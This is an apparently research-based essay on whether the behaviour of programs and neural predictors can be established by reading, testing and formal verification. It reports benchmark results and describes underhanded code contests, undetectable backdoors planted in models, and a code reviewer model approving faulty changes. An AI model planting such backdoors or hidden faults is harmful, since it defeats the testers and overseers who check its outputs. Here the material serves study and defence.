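Language models can now predict the output of many programs without running them. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, tested this on 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to hard contest problems. They gave each program a shorter-running and a longer-running input. In one example, a loop ran five times for the first input and 1,002 times for the second. They also asked the models for the values of certain variables during and after a loop.

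| Model and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values during a loop | Values after a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |

The best score on shorter runs is far above the students' scores on much smaller functions, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Models newer than GPT-5.6 Sol may do better still. The longer inputs also changed which branches ran and how large the numbers became, so run length may not be the only reason for the drop.

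These abilities are still uneven. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 did substantially worse when researchers changed the inputs of a well-known benchmark or rewrote its programs without changing their behaviour. *Debugging code world models* (2026) found that text made up 46 per cent of the outputs on the same benchmark but 73 per cent of the failures by a model trained to simulate Python. This finding is relevant to spreadsheet programs, which produce mostly text.

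Misleading names can also affect models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) gave the students' functions to seven small models. The most accurate model was right 64 per cent of the time with either the original names or meaningless ones, but only 52 per cent with misleading names.

An interpreter can find an exact output more reliably than any reader, so it is more useful to test whether a reader can predict what a program does on all inputs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked models whether each of 2,328 C programs stops on every input. Turing's theorem rules out only a perfect method for this, and GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1 for identifying programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that may run forever, on a measure that penalises both misses and false positives.

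GPT-5 was much worse at supporting its answers. When it correctly said that a program could run forever, it gave a valid description of an endless run only 41 per cent of the time. Scores also fell as programs got longer.

For each of 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to state exactly which inputs make the program run forever. A solver found 87 per cent of its attempts equivalent to the condition people had worked out by hand, and 77 per cent on another 40 programs whose conditions involved squares or products. Someone checking an induced program needs a similar condition, which for program C would be that every number in the list is negative.

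To find faults, a reader also needs to know what the program is meant to do. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook mistakes in one set of functions, such as a wrong rule for leap years. A second set contained faults that a reviewer could recognise only by knowing a specialist convention, such as dividing an insurance premium by 365 instead of the actual number of days. Across four models, the detection rate for such faults ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the subject and the model.

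A reviewer can describe a fault and still approve the code. According to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong software changes in one setting and named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the task did not require the missing behaviour, in which case it read the code correctly but misjudged what the user wanted.

### Code written to deceive its readers

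All these readers were looking at code whose author was not trying to fool them. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants must write code that is as clear and innocent-looking as possible but secretly does something harmful, such as miscounting votes (XcottCraver, 2015, *2014 Winners*). Akesson's *Faking Fissile Material* describes the winning entry for 2015, a program that was supposed to detect nuclear material under a disarmament treaty.

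Even a short program can hide a fault from its readers. One runner-up in the Underhanded C Contest, described in XcottCraver's *2009 Winners!* (2013), was a 71-line program for handling airline baggage. XcottCraver called it extremely readable and noted that it hid its fault with a visual trick instead of a technical one. The contest awards extra points when the fault, once found, could pass for a beginner's mistake, so finding such a fault does not show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

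Attackers have tried similar tricks on real software. In 2003, someone tried to slip a line into the Linux kernel that used one equals sign where a reader would expect two. In C, two equals signs compare values, while one changes a value.

Python rejects that mistake in an ordinary condition but allows others. Changing `xs[1:]` to `xs[1:9]` in program A makes it ignore everything after the ninth number. The change adds only one character, and tests on short lists cannot detect it. A synthesizer that looks only for programs that fit the demonstrations is not designed to disguise this limit, but a reader can still overlook it. A language with no way to select part of a list would rule it out.

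### How large a program people can read reliably

None of these experiments changed only the length of a program, so they do not show how many lines make a program too long to predict by reading. The number of lines is also a poor guide to difficulty. Students failed on functions with fewer than 15 lines, and GPT-5.6 Sol made more mistakes when the same code ran for longer. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the best model correctly answered six of 120 questions about a library routine that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network, and the other settings answered none correctly.

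Finding an invariant can make a long run easier to predict. A reader who sees that `best` in program A is always the largest number so far knows what A will return for a million numbers without following every step. Chen and colleagues gave models an invariant in a small pilot, but could not establish that it improved the models' predictions.

Conditions that affect one another are harder to follow. Ten if-statements can produce 1,024 combinations of outcomes. A reader can take them one at a time if each handles a separate case, as in the program that colours purple shapes by size, but may have to follow many of the combinations if each changes a variable that a later one tests. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found that models' average success at predicting outputs fell from 72 per cent on simple code to 36 per cent on complex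 code. But the number of branches alone is not a dependable measure of difficulty, since Chen and colleagues found no consistent link between it and errors.

The evidence supports a reader's report of a fault more strongly than a report that there is none. Someone who notices the odd branch in program E can prove the fault with a single run. The results from Kaufman and Murali's programmers suggest that a reader who finds nothing in 500 lines could easily have missed a fault, however confident they feel.

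## Whether a neural predictor can only be sampled

According to the third premise of the case for induced programs, nobody can analyse a neural predictor as they would a program, so an outsider can only test it on one input after another.

A trained network's outputs are as settled as a program's. Its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its answers, no longer change after training. If the demonstrations are fixed and the predictor always chooses the most probable next symbol, the weights determine its answer for every list or grid. Hoare's remark about the text of a program therefore applies to a file of weights too, and Albarghouthi makes the same point with the motto that neural networks are programs. Whether the predictor can only be sampled depends on how much anyone can work out from its weights.

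### Two practical advantages of programs

A tester can run a program on the demonstrations and reject it if it fails. The same check reveals little about a transductive predictor, because it reads the demonstrations along with the new input. Given [3,1,2]→3, it can answer correctly for [3,1,2] by copying. The tester could hide that pair and have the predictor infer the output from the other two. But a predictor that sees two pairs may follow a different rule from one that sees all three, so this tests its general reliability more than the answers it will give later.

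Programs also take far less time per test run, because they do much less arithmetic. A network the size of Li and colleagues' needs about 14 trillion operations to write the 900 cells of the largest grid, while a program that reflects the grid only copies 900 numbers.

These differences make programs easier to test, but they don't show that testing is the only way to examine a network.

### Proving a bound for two neurons

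A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A very small network, N, takes two numbers a and b and has two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(b − a), h₂ = ReLU(a), output = h₁ + h₂.

For [5,4], h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 5, so N returns 5. N returns the larger number whenever a is at least 0. If b is larger, the output is (b − a) + a = b, and otherwise it is 0 + a = a. When a is negative, N can be wrong. For example, it returns 1 for [-2,-1] instead of -1.

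A tester who wants to prove that N never returns more than 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1 can try interval analysis, which works on networks much as it does on code.

1. b − a is in [−1,1], so h₁ is in [0,1].
2. a is in [0,1], so h₂ is in [0,1].
3. The output is therefore in [0,2].

This is correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of 2 would need h₁ = 1, which requires a = 0, and h₂ = 1, which requires a = 1. The analysis doesn't account for both neurons using the same a.

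Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing h₁ with this line gives an output of at most (b − a + 1)/2 + a, which simplifies to (a + b + 1)/2 and cannot exceed 1.5. Other verifiers track zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance in each of several directions.

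Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by dividing the problem into cases, computing a bound for each, and dividing any case that is still unsettled. Here it can split on the first neuron. The second needs no split because a is never negative in this range. The output is b when b ≥ a and a otherwise. Neither can exceed 1, so checking two cases proves the property for infinitely many inputs.

If the tester widens the range to [−1,1], the property no longer holds, and the same method finds a = −1 and b = 1, for which N returns 2. A verifier can therefore expose N's fault on negative numbers without anyone thinking of a negative test input.

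### Why verification can be slow

Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so with 300 such neurons there could be 2^300, or about 10^90. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits in a ReLU network. Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and a quick method for one would yield quick methods for all.

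The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which is 0 when both are false and 1 otherwise. A network can combine many of these conditions, so a verifier that always answered quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

This describes the worst case. An annual competition for network verifiers includes 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 tools solved all of them.

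### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, limits on its inputs, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 (94 per cent). It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108.

| What the tool has to establish | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
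|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft collision-avoidance network gives suitable advice | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| A controller's safety certificate holds in every state within set limits | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% |
| Predicted settings for a power grid stay close enough to its physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 98.6% |
| Small pixel changes do not alter a photograph's label (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 100% |
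| The same for small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
| The same for two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |

Other properties concerned monotonicity, for example that a larger input to a database estimator never produces a smaller estimate. VGGNet16 was the largest network, but it had only 18 problems. The transformers were about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because the team that proposed these problems had removed the easy ones, and partly because transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

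A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The benchmark's designers had already excluded most cases with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the main track, and even the winner gave one.

Rounding also causes difficulty, because a proof usually assumes exact arithmetic. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that add a network's numbers in different orders can likewise produce slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to exceed the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

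The 2026 rules required every counterexample to respect the input limits exactly, and the organisers checked each one by running the network in one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on an input very close to a boundary can still depend on such details. The weights determine every output only if the software and hardware are also fixed. Program A does not have this problem because it only compares whole numbers.

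### A proof about nearby inputs

Most of the image properties require a network's answer to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the transformer problems, each of an image's 3,072 values may move by one step on a scale from 0 to 255. About 10^1466 images fall within that range, far more than anyone could test, but a proof still covers only about one in 10^5932 of the roughly 10^7398 possible images of that size.

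A proof about N can be equally narrow. Whenever a is within 0.1 of 5 and b is within 0.1 of 4, the first neuron is off and N returns a, the larger number. A proof of this covers infinitely many lists close to a demonstration, but not [-2,-1].

The idea of a nearby input may not even apply to grid puzzles. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change in brightness, but in a puzzle that depends on counting or symmetry, changing one cell can change the right answer. A predictor whose output stayed the same would then be wrong.

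Some proofs cover every input within wide limits, as in the competition's controller problems, but those networks take at most six numbers as input. A transductive predictor has to read a grid that can have 900 cells, as well as the demonstrations.

### Attempts on language models

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why testing alone cannot prove a property of a language model. If the tester cannot use the model's internals, a proof may require a query for every possible text. Models read and write text in units called tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens. The same limit applies to a Python program whose code the tester cannot see, so a general proof has to use the model's internals or the program's code.

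Researchers have begun to do this for single layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proven bounds on attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, in the first two layers of GPT-2. GPT-2 is small by current standards, with 124 million parameters. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how closely simplified, more readable versions of individual layers match the originals when someone replaces words with synonyms. They did this for every layer of GPT-2 and for other models with up to about two billion parameters.

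Combining such results into a proof about a whole model is harder. The set of values that one layer can produce must fit inside the set for which the next layer's bound holds. For one layer of GPT-2, the sets the researchers used were about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff note that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Some desirable properties would be false anyway, since replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token in 21 per cent of cases.

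*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works on whole models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For a single prompt, it bounds the probability that the model's response has some property. Language models usually sample each token from probabilities they have computed. BEAVER reads those probabilities directly and explores the possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one.

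Suppose a predictor receives the list [2,9], and BEAVER has established that the predictor answers 9 with probability 0.70 and 2 with probability 0.20. The responses BEAVER has not yet explored have a total probability of 0.10, so the probability that the predictor answers with the largest number is between 0.70 and 0.80. Exploring more responses narrows this range, which contains the true probability at every stage.

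One test of BEAVER used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text from Llama 3.3 70B. For 279 of them, BEAVER proved that the model would produce toxic text with a probability above 10 per cent. A method that sampled responses and added up their exact probabilities could prove this for only 34, although it used over four times as much computation. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. An automatic classifier decided what counted as toxic, so any mistakes it made would carry over into the proofs.

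BEAVER replaces sampling over a model's possible responses to one prompt. To draw conclusions about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues still sampled the prompts and calculated a confidence interval. They also limited responses to 32 tokens, far too few to write out a large grid, and the number of responses to explore grows quickly with length. A predictor that always chooses the most probable symbol has only one possible response to each prompt, so a single run is enough to check it without BEAVER.

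### Estimating an average without running the network

Even an average over all inputs can sometimes be calculated without sampling. Suppose a and b in network N are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The mean of ReLU(a) is then 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The difference b − a follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, so the mean of ReLU(b − a) is 1/√π, or about 0.564. N's average output is the sum of these two means, about 0.963.

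This average was calculated without running N. An estimate from a sample of 10,000 inputs would typically be off by about 0.008. The calculation also shows that something is wrong with N, because its average is higher than 0.564, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

In a deeper network, the values entering later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the input distribution and calculates how the weights change them at each layer. Tracking higher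 orders takes more computation but is usually more accurate.

The researchers work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit unconnected with the ARC puzzles. They tested the method on networks with random weights and four layers of 256 neurons between input and output. It was more accurate than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, over a very wide range of operation counts, and in some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many operations. They measured both methods' errors against averages over about 17 billion samples.

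The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one experiment, the network's last step checked whether a value exceeded 3, and the task was to estimate how often it did. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the new method had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. Sampling with the same amount of computation would miss such an event in about 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run would overestimate its probability by a factor of at least 100.

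This result contradicts the claim that an outsider can only sample a network, but the method is not yet useful for checking predictors.

- It relies on random weights, while a predictor's weights come from training. The theoretical guarantee is itself an average over random networks, so it does not limit the error for any particular one.
- The inputs follow a bell curve. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of spreadsheet columns or grid puzzles.
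- It estimates an average or a probability. Unlike a verifier, it does not prove that a failure never happens, and it does not identify an input that causes one.
- Its accuracy falls as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, its most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

The method is also often slower than sampling in practice, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise the code. They expect trained networks to be much more difficult, since training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track.

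### A conjecture about matching sampling

An average over n random runs of a network has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the outputs divided by n. *Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, which says that reasoning from a network's structure can do at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network. The researchers expect that such an explanation always exists. It may be about as long as the network's weights. The principle requires the method to handle many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

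The post illustrates the possible gain with an event that happens only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions are all true. The event has a probability of 10^−18, so finding it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

The principle is a conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center does not yet have a formal definition of reasoning from structure. Even if the conjecture is true, it would not make networks readable, because the explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the weights, and only an algorithm would use it. In a further version of the conjecture, another algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. This version matters more in practice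 because a tester cannot use an explanation that nobody can find.

### Searching for a failure

A tester who only wants to find a failure can use the weights to direct the search. From the weights, the tester can compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would affect the output. Suppose the tester wants N to return more than 1 and starts from a = −0.1 and b = 0.2. The gradient there shows that lowering a and raising b increases the output. Following it to the edge of the allowed range leads to the input [-1,1], for which N returns 2.

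At a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the first neuron is off, and the gradient points only toward larger a. A search starting there ends at a = 1 with an output of exactly 1 and misses the failure. Searches therefore start from many points.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, searched for counterexamples in this way and then tried to prove the property without branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 per cent as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27 per cent as many. A simple search was good at finding failures on these problems, but proving their absence took much more sophisticated methods. The exception was a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples from gradient searches, where SuperSimple found none and the winner found 45.

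A search over text or grids cannot make tiny changes to a word or a colour, but it can still use the model's internals to choose which words or colours to replace. Fuzzers and solvers do a comparable job for code.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who builds a network can make its faults much harder to find. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's answer when the input contains a secret signal.

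In their first construction, the signal is a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only run the network has practically no chance of finding an input that triggers the backdoor. A stronger version of program E could use the same method. But a reader of the program could see that it checks a signature, which a program for finding the largest number has no reason to do.

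The second construction applies to certain simple networks whose training begins with random numbers. The attacker plants the backdoor by choosing numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Under another cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can distinguish the resulting network from one trained with truly random numbers, even given all the weights and the training data.

This result also limits verifiers. A sound verifier can never certify that a backdoored network is safe from small changes to its input, because the network is not safe. The verifier cannot quickly certify the honest network either, because its verdict would then distinguish the two networks, which the result rules out. The construction covers only particular kinds of network, so it does not show that every predictor could contain such a backdoor.

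Wu and colleagues expect that handling maliciously chosen networks would require access to the process that selected the weights. A developer who keeps full training records would have that access, but an outsider who receives only the finished network would not.

### Programs that are no easier to analyse

Complexity theory can be used to compare kinds of model in general. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is to answer three questions about models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time to answer a question grows only polynomially with the model's size.

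| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to alter the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that fixes the answer, whatever the others are? | NP-complete | Fast | Harder than NP-complete, as far as anyone knows |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | Fast | At least as hard as NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete |

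This table compares ReLU networks with decision trees and linear models, which are both far more limited than Python. ReLU networks are never easier than either, which supports the common view that they are hard to interpret. But in the worst case, an arbitrary program in a general-purpose language is harder to analyse than a ReLU network, because Rice's theorem rules out any method that always gives a correct answer for such programs, while such methods do exist for ReLU networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier that always reaches a verdict on a ReLU network if it has enough time.

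Writing something as code does not make it easier to analyse. A few dozen lines of Python can load a predictor's eight billion weights and carry out its multiplications. The result is an explicit program that anyone can run on new inputs, but it is as hard to understand as the network. An obfuscated program, rewritten to hide how it works, can also be hard to understand, even without any weights.

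In a similar experiment on networks, the competition used a tool called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that could be either on or off. The two leading verifiers solved every problem in a set that included these rewritten networks, while SuperSimple solved 43 per cent. For networks as well as programs, the way something is written can therefore matter as much for verification as what it computes.

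A user of induced programs can avoid some of this difficulty by rejecting any program that is long or contains a large block of unexplained numbers. This rule doesn't work for trained networks, because they consist almost entirely of such numbers. But some short programs, such as Ball and Daniel's function about sums of cubes, are also hard to analyse.

The third premise is therefore wrong as stated, but a weaker version holds. An outsider with access to a network's weights can do more than sample it, and can sometimes prove what it does on every input in a given range. But the methods that work on large language models do not yet establish how those models behave on all inputs, while existing tools can often do this for a short, simply structured program.

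## Inputs outside the rule's domain and parts outside the program's text

On the empty list, programs A and B crash, while C and D return 0. Running or reading the programs is enough to find this out, but the three demonstrations do not show which result, if any, is correct. We can know what a short program does with a particular input and still not know what it should do. The program's text may also not be enough to tell what it does if it calls something the text does not describe, such as an image recogniser.

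### Rules that apply to only some inputs

A partial function gives an output for only some inputs, and those inputs are its domain. "Return the largest element" is partial because an empty list has no largest element. The proof of A handled this with a precondition that the list has at least one element. A guard is code that checks such a condition before the rest of the program runs.

Spreadsheet programs are often partial. In the language that Gulwani designed for Excel, the result is undefined if none of a program's conditions match the input. One example program extracts the month from dates such as 01/21/2001, 22.02.2002 and 2003-23-03, with separate branches for text that contains a slash, a dot or a hyphen. Its result is undefined for "21 January 2001", which contains none of these.

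These conditions are a poor guide to the domain. The system learns each condition only to separate the demonstrations in one format from those in the others, and "contains a slash" is enough for that. Given "n/a", the program takes everything before the first slash and returns "n" as the month. If all the demonstrations can share one branch, the system learns no condition.

*CLX* (Jin, Cafarella and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger with an imaginary support worker who uses FlashFill to put 10,000 phone numbers into one format. After several rounds of corrections, every number is right. On the next file, the same program turns +1 724-285-5210 into (1) 724-285, losing the last four digits.

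### Inferring a guard from the demonstrations

A tool can try to infer the domain from observed inputs. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a program that records the values of other programs' variables as they run and tests 75 kinds of statement on them, such as "x is never zero" or "this list is sorted". It reports statements that held on every run as likely invariants, and those that held whenever a function started form a likely precondition. The statements listed in Daikon's manual include upper and lower bounds on the elements of a list and, as an option, the absence of repeated numbers.

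For the inputs [3,1,2], [5,4] and [7], four statements of this general kind are true:

- The list has between one and three elements.
- Every number is between 1 and 7.
- No number occurs twice.
- No number is larger than the first.

A guard that requires all four accepts only 98 lists, including the three demonstrations. A, B and C give the same output on all 98, because the first number is always positive and the largest. The guard removes the ambiguity between A and B only by rejecting [2,9] and every other list on which they differ. It also rejects [8], so it is too strict whether the demonstrator wanted the largest number or the first.

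Ernst and colleagues recognise that a statement may hold on a few runs by coincidence. Daikon therefore estimates the probability of such a coincidence and reports the statement only if that probability is below a limit the user sets. A simplified version of this test gives these results for three statements about the demonstrations.

| Statement | Assumption | Probability of holding by chance |
|---|---|---|
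| No number is larger than the first | Each list is in random order | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6 |
| No list is empty | Half of all lists are empty | (1/2)³ = 1/8 |
| Every number is positive | Half of all numbers are positive | (1/2)⁶ = 1/64 |

With a limit of 5 per cent, only "every number is positive" remains. Used as a guard, it wrongly accepts the empty list, which has no numbers to violate it, so A still crashes. It also unnecessarily rejects [4,-2], for which A and B both return 4. With a limit of 1 per cent, none of the three statements remains, so there is no guard.

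More demonstrations can show that a guard is too tight, if it rejects one of the new inputs, but not that it is too loose. Every demonstration lies inside the domain, so a guard that accepts everything agrees with all of them. To show that a guard is too loose, the demonstrator would have to give a different kind of example, such as "[] has no answer".

General knowledge can help fill this gap. *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023) uses a language model to propose conditions for an action, for example that a restaurant search needs a city and a type of cuisine, and then discards proposals that conflict with the demonstrations. A model would probably propose "the list is not empty" for A, but the demonstrations are also consistent with A having no condition.

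Another approach is to run the program on more inputs and see where it crashes. *A Query-Based Constraint Acquisition Approach for Enhanced Precision in Program Precondition Inference* (Menguy, Bardin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to look for the weakest precondition, the loosest condition that guarantees a run without errors. Its tool, PreCA, chooses each test to rule out some of the remaining candidate conditions. PreCA always finds the weakest precondition if its candidates can express it and every test run finishes.

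One example is a C function that looks for the first element of one array that also occurs in another. PreCA found the exact condition with 45 tests. Daikon inferred a wrong condition from 100 random tests and no condition at all from 1,000. PIE, described in *Data-driven precondition inference with learned features* (Sharma, 2016), can create new candidate conditions during the search. It succeeded with 10,000 random tests but not with 1,000.

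This approach would give the condition "the list is not empty" for A and B, but no condition for C and D, because they never crash on a list of numbers. The result depends on how someone happened to write the program. If a shopkeeper wants 0 for a day without sales, a guard taken from A would reject the empty list even though 0 is the right answer.

### Stopping, leaving a blank or asking

After a guard rejects an input, the program can stop with an error, abstain or ask. Abstaining means returning an explicit "no answer" marker and continuing with the next input.

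| Response | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with an error | Nobody can mistake it for an answer | One bad row can halt a run over thousands |
| Abstain | The other rows still get answers | A later formula may count the blank as 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | The reply is a new demonstration | Someone who knows the answer must be available |

The best choice depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a question takes a minute of the user's time and an unnoticed error wastes an hour, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above one in sixty.

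Gulwani's prototype combined these responses. It ran all the programs it had found on each row and filled in the cell if they agreed. If their outputs differed, it filled in the highest-ranked output and highlighted the cell. If none gave an output, it wrote ?? to prompt the user for one. For the input n/a, it would highlight the month cell, because a program that takes the first two characters also fits the slash demonstration and returns "n/".

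Gulwani notes that the user only has to narrow the programs down to ones that agree on the rows in the spreadsheet, though they may still differ on other inputs. This is enough for someone looking at a finished column, but not if the program will run unattended on next month's rows.

Programs can also agree on a row that the rule was never meant to cover. *Maximizing correctness with minimal user effort to learn data transformations* presents a method for choosing a small set of rows for the user to check. The method combines disagreement between programs with other warning signs, such as a crash or a row that looks unlike the demonstrations. In 98 per cent of the simulated rounds that contained errors, the flagged rows included at least one.

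One of the failures involved tuition fees. The demonstrations extracted $33,926 from "$33,926 per year (full-time)" and $42,296 from "$42,296 per program (full-time)". For "$1,286 per credit (full-time)", the user wanted no price, because $1,286 was not the full cost. The system did not flag this row because it looked so much like the other two. A guard based on appearance can't detect an input that differs from the demonstrations only in meaning.

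Jin and colleagues built a tool that makes unusual rows easier to notice. It groups the inputs by pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits, and the user checks the patterns instead of the rows. A number that starts with +1 would appear as its own pattern. When they made the data 30 times larger, users' checking time grew by a factor of 1.3, compared with 11.4 for FlashFill.

### When the program calls a recogniser

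Some rules need information that ordinary code can't easily extract. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cutting out each person in a photo who is holding a baseball bat. The program uses a neural network to detect people and bats, then finds every person next to a bat and crops the photo around them.

In one photo, the network fails to detect the bat held by the person in the middle. The correct program then produces an output that differs from the demonstration, so a system that keeps only programs consistent with the demonstrations rejects it. Consistency is therefore not a necessary condition for a correct program when the recogniser can make mistakes, although Devlin and colleagues called it one.

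Barnaby and colleagues replace each of the network's labels with a prediction set, a set of labels that very probably includes the true one. Suppose a user wants to count the entries above 5 in a handwritten ledger, and the prediction sets for its four digits are {3}, {0,8}, {6,9} and {7}. The correct program returns 2 if the second digit is 0 and 3 if it is 8. If the demonstration's output is 2, the system keeps the program because 2 is one of its possible results.

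This leniency also lets more wrong programs through. The system therefore asks the user to label an image or supply another output, and repeats this until all remaining programs are equivalent. It found the right program for 98 per cent of 112 tasks, after an average of 4.9 rounds. Earlier methods, which did not allow for the network's mistakes, found it for at most 65 per cent.

Finding the right program does not repair the network, so the program will still leave out the person in the middle even though its text states the user's rule correctly.

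### What a proof about the text is worth

Suppose a program uses a recogniser to read handwritten numbers from a page and passes them to A. The proof of A holds for every non-empty list of numbers, including a misread one. All it establishes about the page is that the output is the largest number on it if the recogniser reads every number correctly.

How often the condition holds depends on the recogniser. If there are 20 objects in a scene and the recogniser gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the probability that it gets them all right is

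0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The proof therefore applies to about two scenes in three. To get every object right in 99 per cent of scenes, the recogniser would have to identify about 99.95 per cent of objects correctly.

Mistakes are rarely independent, because one blurred photo can spoil many readings. The share of scenes free of mistakes would be 98 per cent if all the mistakes fell in the same scenes, but only 60 per cent if no scene had more than one.

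The output can also be right when a reading is wrong. If a page contains a 9, misreading a 3 as a 2 does not change the largest digit. But if the program adds up the digits, any single misreading changes the total.

If a program calls a language model or an outside service, the owner of that model or service can change it without changing the program's text. Hoare's claim that the text determines all of a program's consequences was about running it in a given environment. If a program gets today's exchange rate from a service, or queries a model that the provider updates overnight, yesterday's tests may no longer describe the program's behavior. Recording the model's version helps if the provider keeps that version available.

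A tester can still prove statements that hold whatever the outside part returns. For example, A always returns one of the numbers that the recogniser reported, however bad the recogniser is. *Forethought* (2026) builds programs on a similar principle. Small language models make narrow judgements, and ordinary code checks each result against a contract, which states what the model may return. A contract for a digit reader could reject the letter x, but it couldn't detect a 0 misread as an 8. The paper explicitly uses "verification" to mean contract checks and empirical tests, not a formal proof of the whole program.

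### Precise tasks and perceptual tasks

Explicit code does worst on the tasks most likely to need a learned part. In experiments by Li and colleagues, direct prediction beat code on perceptual judgements, while code was better at combining several ideas. They trained many models from different random starting points to check that this split was not due to chance. Models of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, which differed from those the other kind solved.

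Python programs had generated all the training puzzles, so the advantage on perceptual puzzles did not come from training on puzzles that code could not express. Each cell of an ARC grid holds exactly one colour, so blurred images do not explain the advantage either. Code can measure a shape exactly, but its author has to define what makes a ragged shape "more horizontal than vertical", and two precise definitions may classify the same shape differently. A network can learn the judgement from examples without a written definition.

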